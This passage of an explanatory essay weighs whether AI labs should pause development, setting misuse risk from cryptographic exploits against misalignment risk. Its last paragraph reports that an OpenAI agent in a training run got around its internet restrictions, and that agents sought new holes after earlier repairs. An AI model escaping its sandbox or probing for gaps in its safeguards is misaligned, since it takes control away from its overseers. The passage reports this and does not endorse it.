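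Getting laboratories to slow down together is harder, because any laboratory that refuses can continue. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in December that "American labs are not the only research labs", though they were arguing for faster migration rather than against a slowdown.

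A pause by one careful company could increase the risk of misuse. If the company is five months ahead of its rivals and pauses for five months while they carry on, it loses its lead. A rival may then be first to find the next weakness in a common algorithm, and might sell the attack or give it to a government instead of reporting it. A year's delay across the whole industry, however, would give everyone another year to replace old cryptography.

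A pause at one company protects more against misalignment than against misuse, because that company's agents cannot break into anything while they are switched off, whatever its rivals do. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If those safeguards only close the latest security hole, the agents will probably look for another, as they did after OpenAI's repairs in July.
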